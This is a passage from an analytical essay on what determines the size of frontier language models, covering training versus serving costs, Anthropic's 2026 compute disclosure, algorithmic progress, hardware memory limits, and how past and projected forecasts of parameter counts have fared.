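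In his interview with Patel, Pope used a shortcut to estimate how far this goes. When one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest where the two are about equal. He assumed that this also holds for the costs of pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning (in which it practises tasks and learns from its successes) and serving. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter, compared with six in training, but chips are only about a third as efficient when generating text, so the two differences roughly cancel out. A model should therefore serve about as many tokens as it sees in pretraining.

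Pope guessed that a leading model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months before its successor arrives, which comes to more than 200 trillion tokens. Patel had heard that a leading model was trained on 150 trillion, which is similar. Pope also guessed that such a model has 100 billion active parameters. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training it on 150 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 1,500 tokens per active parameter, 75 times Chinchilla's ratio.

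Most of that extra data can pay for itself. Suppose that both exponents in the formula for loss are 0.35, which is close to published estimates, and that the best ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter, as for a model with 8x sparsity. These two models would then predict text equally well:

| | Compute-optimal model | Pope's example |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 270 billion | 100 billion |
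| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 150 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute to serve 200 trillion tokens | 10.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Total | 16 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The smaller model takes 73% more compute to train but less in total once it has served about 110 trillion tokens. If chips are a third as efficient when serving as when training, it takes less total chip time after fewer than 40 trillion. With these exponents, though, a model less than about a seventh of the compute-optimal size can't reach the same loss however much data it is trained on.

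Cheaper chips would not reverse this choice. If chip prices fell by 90%, training and serving would both cost a tenth as much, and the smaller model would still be cheaper. A company might use the savings to build a larger model, but it would still train that model far past the compute-optimal point as long as people used it heavily. So heavy use, relative to the training budget, can keep models small even while hardware improves.

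### Anthropic's disclosure

Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 is 1.3 trillion active parameters trained on 160 trillion tokens. Pope's example has 100 billion active parameters and slightly less training data. Training a model of the size Nesov estimates takes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 14 times as much as Pope's example. Nesov assumed that developers train for three months on a cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100s and choose the compute-optimal size, while Pope assumed that they balance training against serving. Neither had inside information about the models.

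In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that help to choose between them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less, he wrote, and public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws. He now thinks that algorithmic progress has been the main cause of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

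凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan went further, saying a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credited better algorithms for much of the recent improvement.

If these models were compute-optimal, the square-root rule limits their size. Dividing 10²⁶ by 6 × 120 and taking the square root gives about 0.37 trillion active parameters. The result depends on the assumed ratio of data to parameters:

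| Sparsity | Tokens per active parameter | Most active parameters | Most total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 120 | 0.37 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| 8x | 60 | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 30x | 240 | 0.26 trillion | 7.9 trillion |

Anthropic probably trained most of these models past the compute-optimal point, which would make them smaller still. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the 10²⁶ FLOP also include reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning used half of the compute, the limit in the first row would fall to 0.26 trillion active parameters. Pope's example, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is just under Kaplan's figure, while Nesov's estimate is 13 times above it.

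Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" still allows the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He accepted that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. He had guessed that these models had 650 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He now guesses 450 billion, with about 60 training tokens per active parameter, which comes to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

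In his reply, he also considers the case where Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If it was compute-optimal at 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, it would have about 0.6 to 0.9 trillion active parameters, well above the limit for most Claude models but well below his earlier figure of 1.3 trillion for the largest models of 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes the fivefold price of Mythos as a sign that it is about five times as large, though prices are weak evidence of size.

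The disclosure suggests that Anthropic could have trained much larger models. If Nesov is right about the cluster available to a leading company, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 8% of the cluster's three-month capacity. Memory was probably not the obstacle either, since a 3-trillion-parameter model is about a seventh of the size a GB300 rack could serve at 80 tokens per second.

Anthropic may still have been short of chips, because a company can have too few overall and choose not to use them for a larger model. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) mentions its use in experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

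### How much do better algorithms explain?

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods reach the same capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, since most become too easy within a few years, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next.

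Under the square-root rule, a sixfold gain lets a model with about 40% as many active parameters reach the same capability. A developer can serve the smaller model or keep the size the same and get a more capable model. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens the link between capability and size, but it doesn't determine how large the leading models are.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year. If efficiency grew 6x a year, the combined gain is 30x a year, and efficiency accounts for just over half of that on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. Kaplan's statement that it has "dominated" suggests the high end of that range, at least at Anthropic.

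*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests the rate may be much higher. It measures how quickly later models reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can match such models with much less compute even if the best methods have hardly changed. The 60x rate therefore describes how quickly others catch up with a model trained with excess compute, while estimates like the sixfold one are closer to the progress of the methods themselves.

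Recent Claude models are a more direct example of better methods replacing size. Opus 5.5, from September 2026, has a lower pretraining loss than Fable 5, from June (0.243 versus 0.250). According to 凤凰网, Opus 5.5 has a smaller base model than Fable 5.2, and Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If both are right, Anthropic got better predictions from a smaller model within three months.

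However, hardware and algorithms are not fully separate causes. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help more as training compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts is worth 1.1x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x at 10²⁵. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the real example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage increases with scale, so a developer that stayed at a small scale would have gained much less from it.

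Finding better methods also takes chips. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling research compute would speed up software progress by 37%. If that is roughly right, more hardware can make models much more capable without making them larger.

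### Cases that separate hardware from other causes

If memory for serving was the main limit on model size, developers that got more of it should have built larger models, and those without it should have kept their models small. A few cases come close to testing this.

#### GPT-4.5

Nesov thinks GPT-4.5 may have had about 7 trillion parameters. On the eight-chip Blackwell servers that may have been available before the new racks, he calculates, a model of that size would need a pipeline of five and could generate at most 44 tokens per second. So the hardware of the time did make such a model slow. But it also had a rival that didn't need to be large. 凤凰网 reports these scores, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks:

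| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining compute and any increase in size did help. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that OpenAI got the improvement mostly from reinforcement learning, without a larger model. (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the capability scores come from different test settings.)

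Chips were scarce too. Josh You estimated, as reported in Transformer, that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for users and experiments. Training models to reason offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

The most telling evidence is that, as Nesov notes, OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, even after it had more racks. He believes it used GPT-4o's base model for o3 and then for GPT-5.1. If memory had been the main obstacle, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 should have followed. But OpenAI may have started on a better base model by then, so this is suggestive but not proof.

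#### Chinese models

Nesov argues that memory limits how many total parameters Chinese developers' models have, while compute limits how many are active per token. He says the developers design their models for older serving systems, which can hold about a trillion parameters, and fill the space with inactive ones. If they had more compute for training and serving, he says, they would get a better model from the same memory by activating more parameters per token.

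This fits the first trillion-parameter models from China, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than twice what a short pipeline of H100 or H200 servers could serve at 80 tokens per second. Moonshot AI could be using a longer pipeline or, as DeepSeek does, spreading experts over many servers. Either would show that developers can get around the memory limit. Moonshot could also be renting larger systems, in which case K3 would not be a test of that limit.

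American companies seem to have used little of their advantage in memory to make models larger. A pair of GB200 racks could serve a model about 21 times as large as a pair of H100 servers could, but Li's central estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, at 4.7 and 3.5 trillion parameters, are only 1.7 and 1.3 times K3's size. Even at 15 trillion parameters, the top of Li's range, GPT-5.5 would be about five times as large as K3.

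Hardware influences a model's shape more clearly than its size. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek shaped its model's experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs. He also says OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's, so different hardware appeals to each company.

#### Google and xAI

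Google should be the best test, because it had large scale-up systems years before Nvidia's customers did. If the eight-chip server kept other companies' models small in 2024, Gemini should have been several times larger than GPT-4o. Google has not published Gemini's size, but the size of a 2024 Gemini model would be more useful evidence than anything else in this section.

xAI's models went from 3 trillion parameters to about 0.5 trillion and back up to 2 trillion while its hardware only improved. Hardware can't explain the fall. A likelier reason is that the larger models weren't good enough to justify their cost. Transformer reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

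### Was hardware the primary cause?

From 2018 to 2020, training compute was the main limit on model size, but better chips did little to raise that limit. Parameter counts rose 1,500-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-3, while the usual improvement in chips over two years would have supported less than a doubling. Most of the growth came from OpenAI spending more on a single training run and using most of the extra compute to make models larger.

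From 2020 to 2022, hardware was not the main reason models were the size they were. GPT-3 was already too large for the amount of compute used to train it, so nobody had reason to build a much larger model.

In 2023 and 2024, hardware was probably the main reason models shrank, because of what it cost to serve large ones. Millions of new users made the price and speed of each token matter, and large models were much more expensive and slower to run on eight-chip servers. Demand prompted the move to smaller models, and distillation reduced the capability lost in making it. But with 2026's racks, OpenAI could have served a model of GPT-4's size quickly and cheaply, and would have had much less reason to shrink it.

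In 2025, developers were still short of chips, but they had found a better use for them than making models larger. OpenAI got better results from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Hardware limited developers' total compute, and they chose how to divide it based on the returns from reasoning.

Hardware is not the main reason most leading models in 2026 are the size they are. Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest evidence for this, though it covers only one company. The largest models may be exceptions. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is nine times Kaplan's figure. For a model like that, the available training compute may well have limited the number of active parameters, while the new racks left plenty of room for inactive ones.

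## What a hardware trend can tell a forecaster about model size

A hardware trend describes past growth. To forecast model size from it, a forecaster also needs to know how hardware would limit size, for example because a model no longer fits in memory or nobody can afford to train it. Two chip companies did not identify such a limit in 2021 when they predicted models with 100 trillion parameters, more than 50 times the reported size of GPT-4.

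### From a trend to a limit

Suppose that a forecaster in March 2023 had somehow known how hardware would improve up to July 2026, and had scaled up GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters in line with one of the trends. The answer would have depended on which trend they picked:

| Trend used | Growth, March 2023 to July 2026 | Predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip (1.36x a year) | 2.8x | 5 trillion |
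| HBM per chip (80 to 288 GB) | 3.6x | 6.5 trillion |
| Performance per dollar (1.49x a year) | 3.8x | 7 trillion |
| Square root of training compute (5x a year) | 15x | 26 trillion |
| HBM per scale-up system (0.64 to 20.7 TB) | 32x | 58 trillion |

The largest model with a disclosed size in July 2026 was Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Every prediction was too high, and the highest was 12 times the lowest. Perfect knowledge of the hardware would not have helped a forecaster much unless they also knew which quantity, if any, limited model size.

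A forecast based on mechanisms starts with what could stop growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* does this for training compute. The constraints it considers include electric power and chip manufacturing. Companies have discussed data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, which would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In chip manufacturing, advanced packaging is a bottleneck.

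At 8x sparsity, 120 tokens per active parameter and plentiful data, the compute budgets that the power supply would permit suit models with 3.7 to 20 trillion active parameters. The compute range spans a factor of 30, but the size range spans only a factor of 5.5 because model size grows with the square root of compute. Developers may have no use for models this large.

Cheaper hardware can make a larger model feasible without making it worth building. For example, Erdil estimated that the hardware of late 2024 could already serve a 100-trillion-parameter model at $3,000 per million output tokens. At 10–20 tokens per second, one user would pay roughly $110 to $220 an hour, which Erdil noted is close to the cost of hiring a person. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that uses more tokens for reasoning.

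He also gave a reason why better hardware might favour larger models. If a small model and a large one get the same budget for answering a question, the small one may do better when the budget is low. As the budget grows, the small model may fail to follow a long chain of reasoning or miss patterns that the larger one would detect. This mechanism is plausible, and a forecaster could test it by comparing large and small models with equal budgets.

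Slower hardware, for its part, need not mean smaller models. A dollar of training spending has bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If that improvement stopped for three years, a developer with the same budget would have 2.7 times less compute than expected, and the best model would be about 40% smaller. The developer could make up the difference in either of two ways:

- **Spending.** Training compute would still grow 5x a year if spending grew 5x a year instead of 3.5x.
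- **Sparsity.** Going from 8x to about 16x would restore the total number of parameters, though not the number of active ones.

Twice as many weights fit in the same memory at 4 bits as at 8, so narrower number formats can let models grow even if memory capacity doesn't. A slowdown in one hardware trend is therefore weak evidence that growth in model size is slowing.

### The 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

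A well-known failed forecast of model size came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. In 2021, he told Wired that "from talking to OpenAI", he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years.

The claim became firmer as people repeated it. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a writer who had helped spread it revisited what Feldman said. The writer had left out "about" and changed "several years" to "a few years". By then, GPT-4 was due within about a year and a half of the interview, so the writer wondered whether Feldman had meant a different model.

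Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted Feldman when asked about the quote at a question-and-answer session. The number kept circulating anyway, usually as a picture of a small GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4. Altman called it "complete bullshit" in January 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later, and it was reportedly a fifty-sixth of the rumoured size.

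Before Feldman mentioned 100 trillion parameters, NVIDIA (2021) had predicted models of that size by 2023. The prediction appeared on an April 2021 slide that plotted language models from 2018 to 2020 on a logarithmic chart. Jensen Huang explained in his speech that models had grown about 3,000-fold in three years and that their size was now doubling every two and a half months (Rev, *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12*, 2021). At that pace, GPT-3's successors would have passed 100 trillion parameters in spring 2022, so his date may have seemed cautious.

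The same speech gave reason to doubt the forecast. Huang said that training a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer, built from four of its SuperPOD systems. A dense model with 100 times as many parameters needs 100 times as much arithmetic to train on the same data, so Selene would have needed at least 25 years. Finishing in three to four months would have taken 400 SuperPODs, costing $24 billion at the top price of $60 million each.

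The model would also have been hard to serve, because at 16 bits per parameter its weights would take up 200 terabytes, more than the HBM of two full SuperPODs.

Huang also predicted in that speech that models with several trillion parameters would appear by 2022, and they did. Alibaba's M6-10T reached 10 trillion in October 2021. But Alibaba trained it very lightly, so whether it counts depends on what the forecast was about.

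Cerebras announced hardware for the models it expected. VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) reports that the company could link 192 of its machines to support a model of that size. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's CEO, said that models had grown 1,000 times larger in two years. He said the industry was moving past a trillion parameters and Cerebras was raising that limit a hundredfold.

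More than five years later, the largest models that companies are known to be training have about 10 trillion parameters. Training compute has been a bigger obstacle than storage. Even at GPT-3's low ratio of fewer than two training tokens per parameter, a dense 120-trillion-parameter model would need about 160 times the training compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

### Chip makers also respond to models

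Chip companies design their products for the models they expect customers to run, although forecasters often treat hardware as the cause and model size as the effect. Cerebras (2021) made this argument openly at the Hot Chips conference. Its slides plotted the memory and training compute that models needed, from BERT Base, with 110 million parameters in 2018, to a planned model with a trillion. Cerebras then argued that clusters of small chips would handle such models inefficiently.

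Nvidia's Grace processor has a similar origin. In his 2021 speech, Huang described half of a server, in which four GPUs had a total of 320 gigabytes of fast memory. The ordinary processor had a terabyte of memory, but could read it only a fortieth as fast as the GPUs could read theirs. Nvidia wanted to use all 1,320 gigabytes to train AI models, but the standard connection between processor and GPU was too slow, so the company designed its own processor with a faster connection.

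Current racks still have ordinary memory alongside HBM. The Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of ordinary memory and 20.7 terabytes of HBM, according to an NVIDIA datasheet. The ordinary memory does little to raise the limit on model size, though, because reading it is slow. The link to the processor runs at 1.8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis. Even if each of the 72 GPUs had its own such link, the rack could read ordinary memory less than a tenth as fast as HBM. That is fast enough for storing paused conversations, but not for parameters that the chips have to read for every token.

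More recently, the shift to AI agents has influenced hardware design. NVIDIA says its Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator that works alongside Rubin, is built for the low latency and long contexts that agents need. It supplements Rubin's HBM with fast on-chip memory, so it mainly makes models run faster rather than allowing larger ones.

Competition also affects hardware trends. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia asked its suppliers for unusually fast HBM4 to catch up with the memory bandwidth of AMD's rival MI450 chip.

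This feedback makes a correlation between memory and model size hard to interpret. Suppose Nvidia expects models to grow tenfold and builds racks with ten times the memory, and models then grow tenfold because developers have more data and money. Memory and model size would have grown together even if the old racks could have served the new models. A forecaster who attributed the models' growth to the added memory would then expect the next rack to make models larger too.

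Companies plan racks years ahead, so a rack's capacity partly reflects an old forecast of model size. Anyone who forecasts model size from the planned racks may be repeating that old forecast, including its errors.

### How Erdil's predictions have turned out

Erdil made two predictions in December 2024 that are specific enough to score, at least in principle. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He named GPT-5 and Claude 4 as examples. The result depends on how we measure size:

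| Model (2025) | Evidence on its size | Larger than GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion? | Larger on Li's knowledge test, which puts GPT-4 at 630 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion (Musk); about 2 trillion (Li) | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | Unknown | Probably | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 850 billion (Li) | Probably not | Probably |
| GPT-5 | Perhaps the same base model as GPT-4o | Probably not | Probably not |

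Two of the four models were larger than GPT-4's reported size, so Erdil was wrong to say "most", and neither of the two families Erdil named was larger. Three of the four were larger than GPT-4 by Li's estimates, which at least use the same method for every model, so Erdil was right if those estimates are used.

The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Erdil's 80% scores 0.04 if he was right and 0.64 if he was wrong. The evidence weakly suggests he was wrong, because GPT-5 and Claude 4 were the models he had in mind, but their sizes are too uncertain to be sure.

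Erdil's second prediction was a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years, ending around the first half of 2028. The prediction is on course if growth is measured from Grok 3. A tenfold increase would mean 30 trillion parameters, and the largest models known to be in training have about 10 trillion.

The starting point matters too. A tenfold increase from Claude Opus 4.1 would be only 8.5 trillion parameters, and one of those models could prove Erdil wrong as soon as it is released.

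His less formal guess, that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters would win out over much larger ones, has held up well. Li's central estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 fall in that range, as does Kimi K3's size. The newer racks could serve a 100-trillion-parameter model at up to 30 tokens per second, faster than Erdil assumed, but no company is known to have built a model that large.

### Nesov's projections for 2028 to 2031

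Nesov expects much faster growth than Erdil. He projects that the largest models will have 240 trillion total parameters in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion (1,400 trillion) in 2031. His method is to estimate the training budget for each year, find the best model for it, and check whether the hardware could serve that model at 80 tokens per second:

| Year | Training budget (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Most that memory allows |
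|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1.7 quadrillion |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2.9 quadrillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion | – |

For 2028, Nesov assumes that a leading company has 10 gigawatts of computing power and uses 3 of them to train a model for three months on Blackwell chips. That provides 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 30x sparsity, he assumes the best ratio is 240 tokens per active parameter, which gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens. But he assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, 4.5 times fewer than needed. He splits the shortfall equally, training on the data about 2.1 times and making the model about 2.1 times larger. This gives 7.9 trillion active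 parameters and 30 times as many in total.

He expects developers to stay near 8x sparsity in 2027, because a model with 30x sparsity would need 96 trillion parameters, more than memory allows. From 2028 on, he argues, training compute will limit model size instead. In 2028, memory would allow 442 trillion parameters, but the available compute would justify only 240 trillion.

Better chips account for little of the growth in these projections. His 2028 model is more than 20 times as large as his 2026 model, which has about 10 trillion parameters. Training compute grows 15-fold, but a factor of ten comes from using more power. The rest of the growth in model size comes from higher sparsity, which depends on having enough memory, and from the data shortage. If chips did no more arithmetic per watt in 2028 than the H100 does, the projected model would still have about 170 trillion parameters.

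The projections also show that total size is a poor guide to capability. For dense models with plenty of data, a 24-fold increase in size would imply about 576 times as much training compute. Nesov's projected 2028 model uses 15 times as much as his 2026 model, and he estimates that effective compute grows perhaps 20-fold.

Price would probably not rule out such a model. It would have six times as many active parameters as the 2026 model, and Nesov estimates that Rubin does 1.8 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the GB200, so each token would cost about 3.3 times as much. He suggests a price of $165 per million output tokens, only about a third more than the $125 Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

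Nesov's figures may already be too high for 2026, which is a bigger reason for doubt. Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are between a third and a half of Nesov's 10 trillion parameters. If the 2028 projection is too high by the same factor, the true figure would be about 80 to 110 trillion. The largest models of 2026 could still be close to 10 trillion, since nobody outside the companies knows the size of Mythos or Astra.

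### The 2028 memory limit with the reported hardware

Nesov's limit of 442 trillion parameters depends on Nvidia's original plan for 2028. He assumed a pipeline of four Kyber racks, each with 144 Rubin Ultra chips and about 110 terabytes of HBM. Reports from 2026 describe a smaller chip and a later date for the rack. Shilov (*Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026) wrote that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version over manufacturing concerns. Tom's Hardware also reported tests of versions with fewer memory stacks than the 16 Nvidia had announced.

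Our own calculation below applies Nesov's formula to a Rubin Ultra with 192 gigabytes of HBM in 72-chip racks. We assume each chip has eight stacks, each holding 24 gigabytes and supplying 2.75 terabytes per second, the bandwidth Nesov used for the ordinary Rubin.

1. Reading a whole stack takes 24 / 2,750 of a second, or about 8.7 milliseconds.
2. A pipeline of N racks has to satisfy (N + 1) × 8.7 / 2 ≤ 37.5, so N can be at most 7.
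3. Each rack has 13.8 terabytes of HBM. Half of the memory in seven racks is 48.4 terabytes, which holds about 97 trillion 4-bit parameters.

Cutting each rack's memory to an eighth lowers the limit by a factor of only 4.6, from 442 trillion to 97 trillion parameters. The smaller memory stacks take less time to read, so the pipeline can hold seven racks instead of four.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

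| Change | Racks in the pipeline | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 97 trillion |
| 19.2 TB/s per chip instead of 22 | 6 | 83 trillion |
| 256 GB per chip instead of 192 | 5 | 92 trillion |
| Network delay of 2 ms per rack | 5 | 69 trillion |
| 1.8x gain from predicting several tokens, instead of 3x | 4 | 55 trillion |
| 144-chip racks | 7 | 194 trillion |
| 40 tokens per second instead of 80 | 16 | 221 trillion |

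The second row may be the most realistic, since 19.2 terabytes per second is the final figure for the ordinary Rubin. It gives the same limit, 83 trillion, as a pipeline of four ordinary Rubin racks, so on that assumption the limit would not rise between 2027 and 2028.

Network delay is harder to judge. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that the ordinary network's bandwidth rises from 28.8 to 32.4 terabytes per second for each rack in the revised Rubin specifications. Pipelines between racks use this network, so large batches would transfer slightly faster, but the fixed delay for each message may not change.

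If the reports are right, Nesov's claim that training compute becomes the binding constraint in 2028 no longer holds for companies that rely on Nvidia's racks, at least at 30x sparsity and 80 tokens per second. His 240-trillion-parameter model would need 18 racks and generate at most about 37 tokens per second per user. Google's planned TPU groups have far more memory, so the claim could still hold for Google and its customers.

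A company that kept to 80 tokens per second would probably respond by making its model less sparse. By Nesov's method, the best model for the same compute at 8x sparsity has about 75 trillion parameters, which fits within the memory limit. At about 11x sparsity, it would have 97 trillion and just reach the limit. Based on the measured benefits of sparsity, going from 30x to 11x would reduce effective compute by about 40%. That is less than a typical year's growth in training compute, and the loss could be smaller when data are scarce. A memory limit that cuts the number of parameters by more than half might therefore reduce the model's capabilities only modestly.

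### What a forecast of model size should state

Nesov's 2028 projection shows how much the answer can change with details that forecasts often leave out:

| Detail | Example for 2028 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Total or active parameters | The same model, counted both ways | 240 trillion or 7.9 trillion |
| Speed of service | 80 or 40 tokens per second, on the reported hardware | At most 97 trillion or 221 trillion |
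| Hardware roadmap | Nvidia's original plan or the 2026 reports | At most 442 trillion or 97 trillion |
| Data supply | 100 trillion or 400 trillion unique tokens | 330 trillion or 170 trillion |

The model in the last row is larger with less data only because Nesov assumes developers would make up for the shortfall partly by repeating data and partly by adding parameters. A forecaster who expects developers only to repeat data should project a smaller model.

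A forecast of model size should include price as well as speed. A forecast that a 100-trillion-parameter model will be available at $100 per million tokens and 80 tokens per second differs from Erdil's estimate for 2024 and is much more useful.

A forecast of model size also needs a way to check whether it came true, since developers may never disclose the size. Erdil's first prediction is still hard to score because he did not say which models would count or how to measure their size. A better version might cover the largest model that any company offers to the public by the end of 2028, and name a method, such as Li's, for estimating its size if the developer does not publish it.
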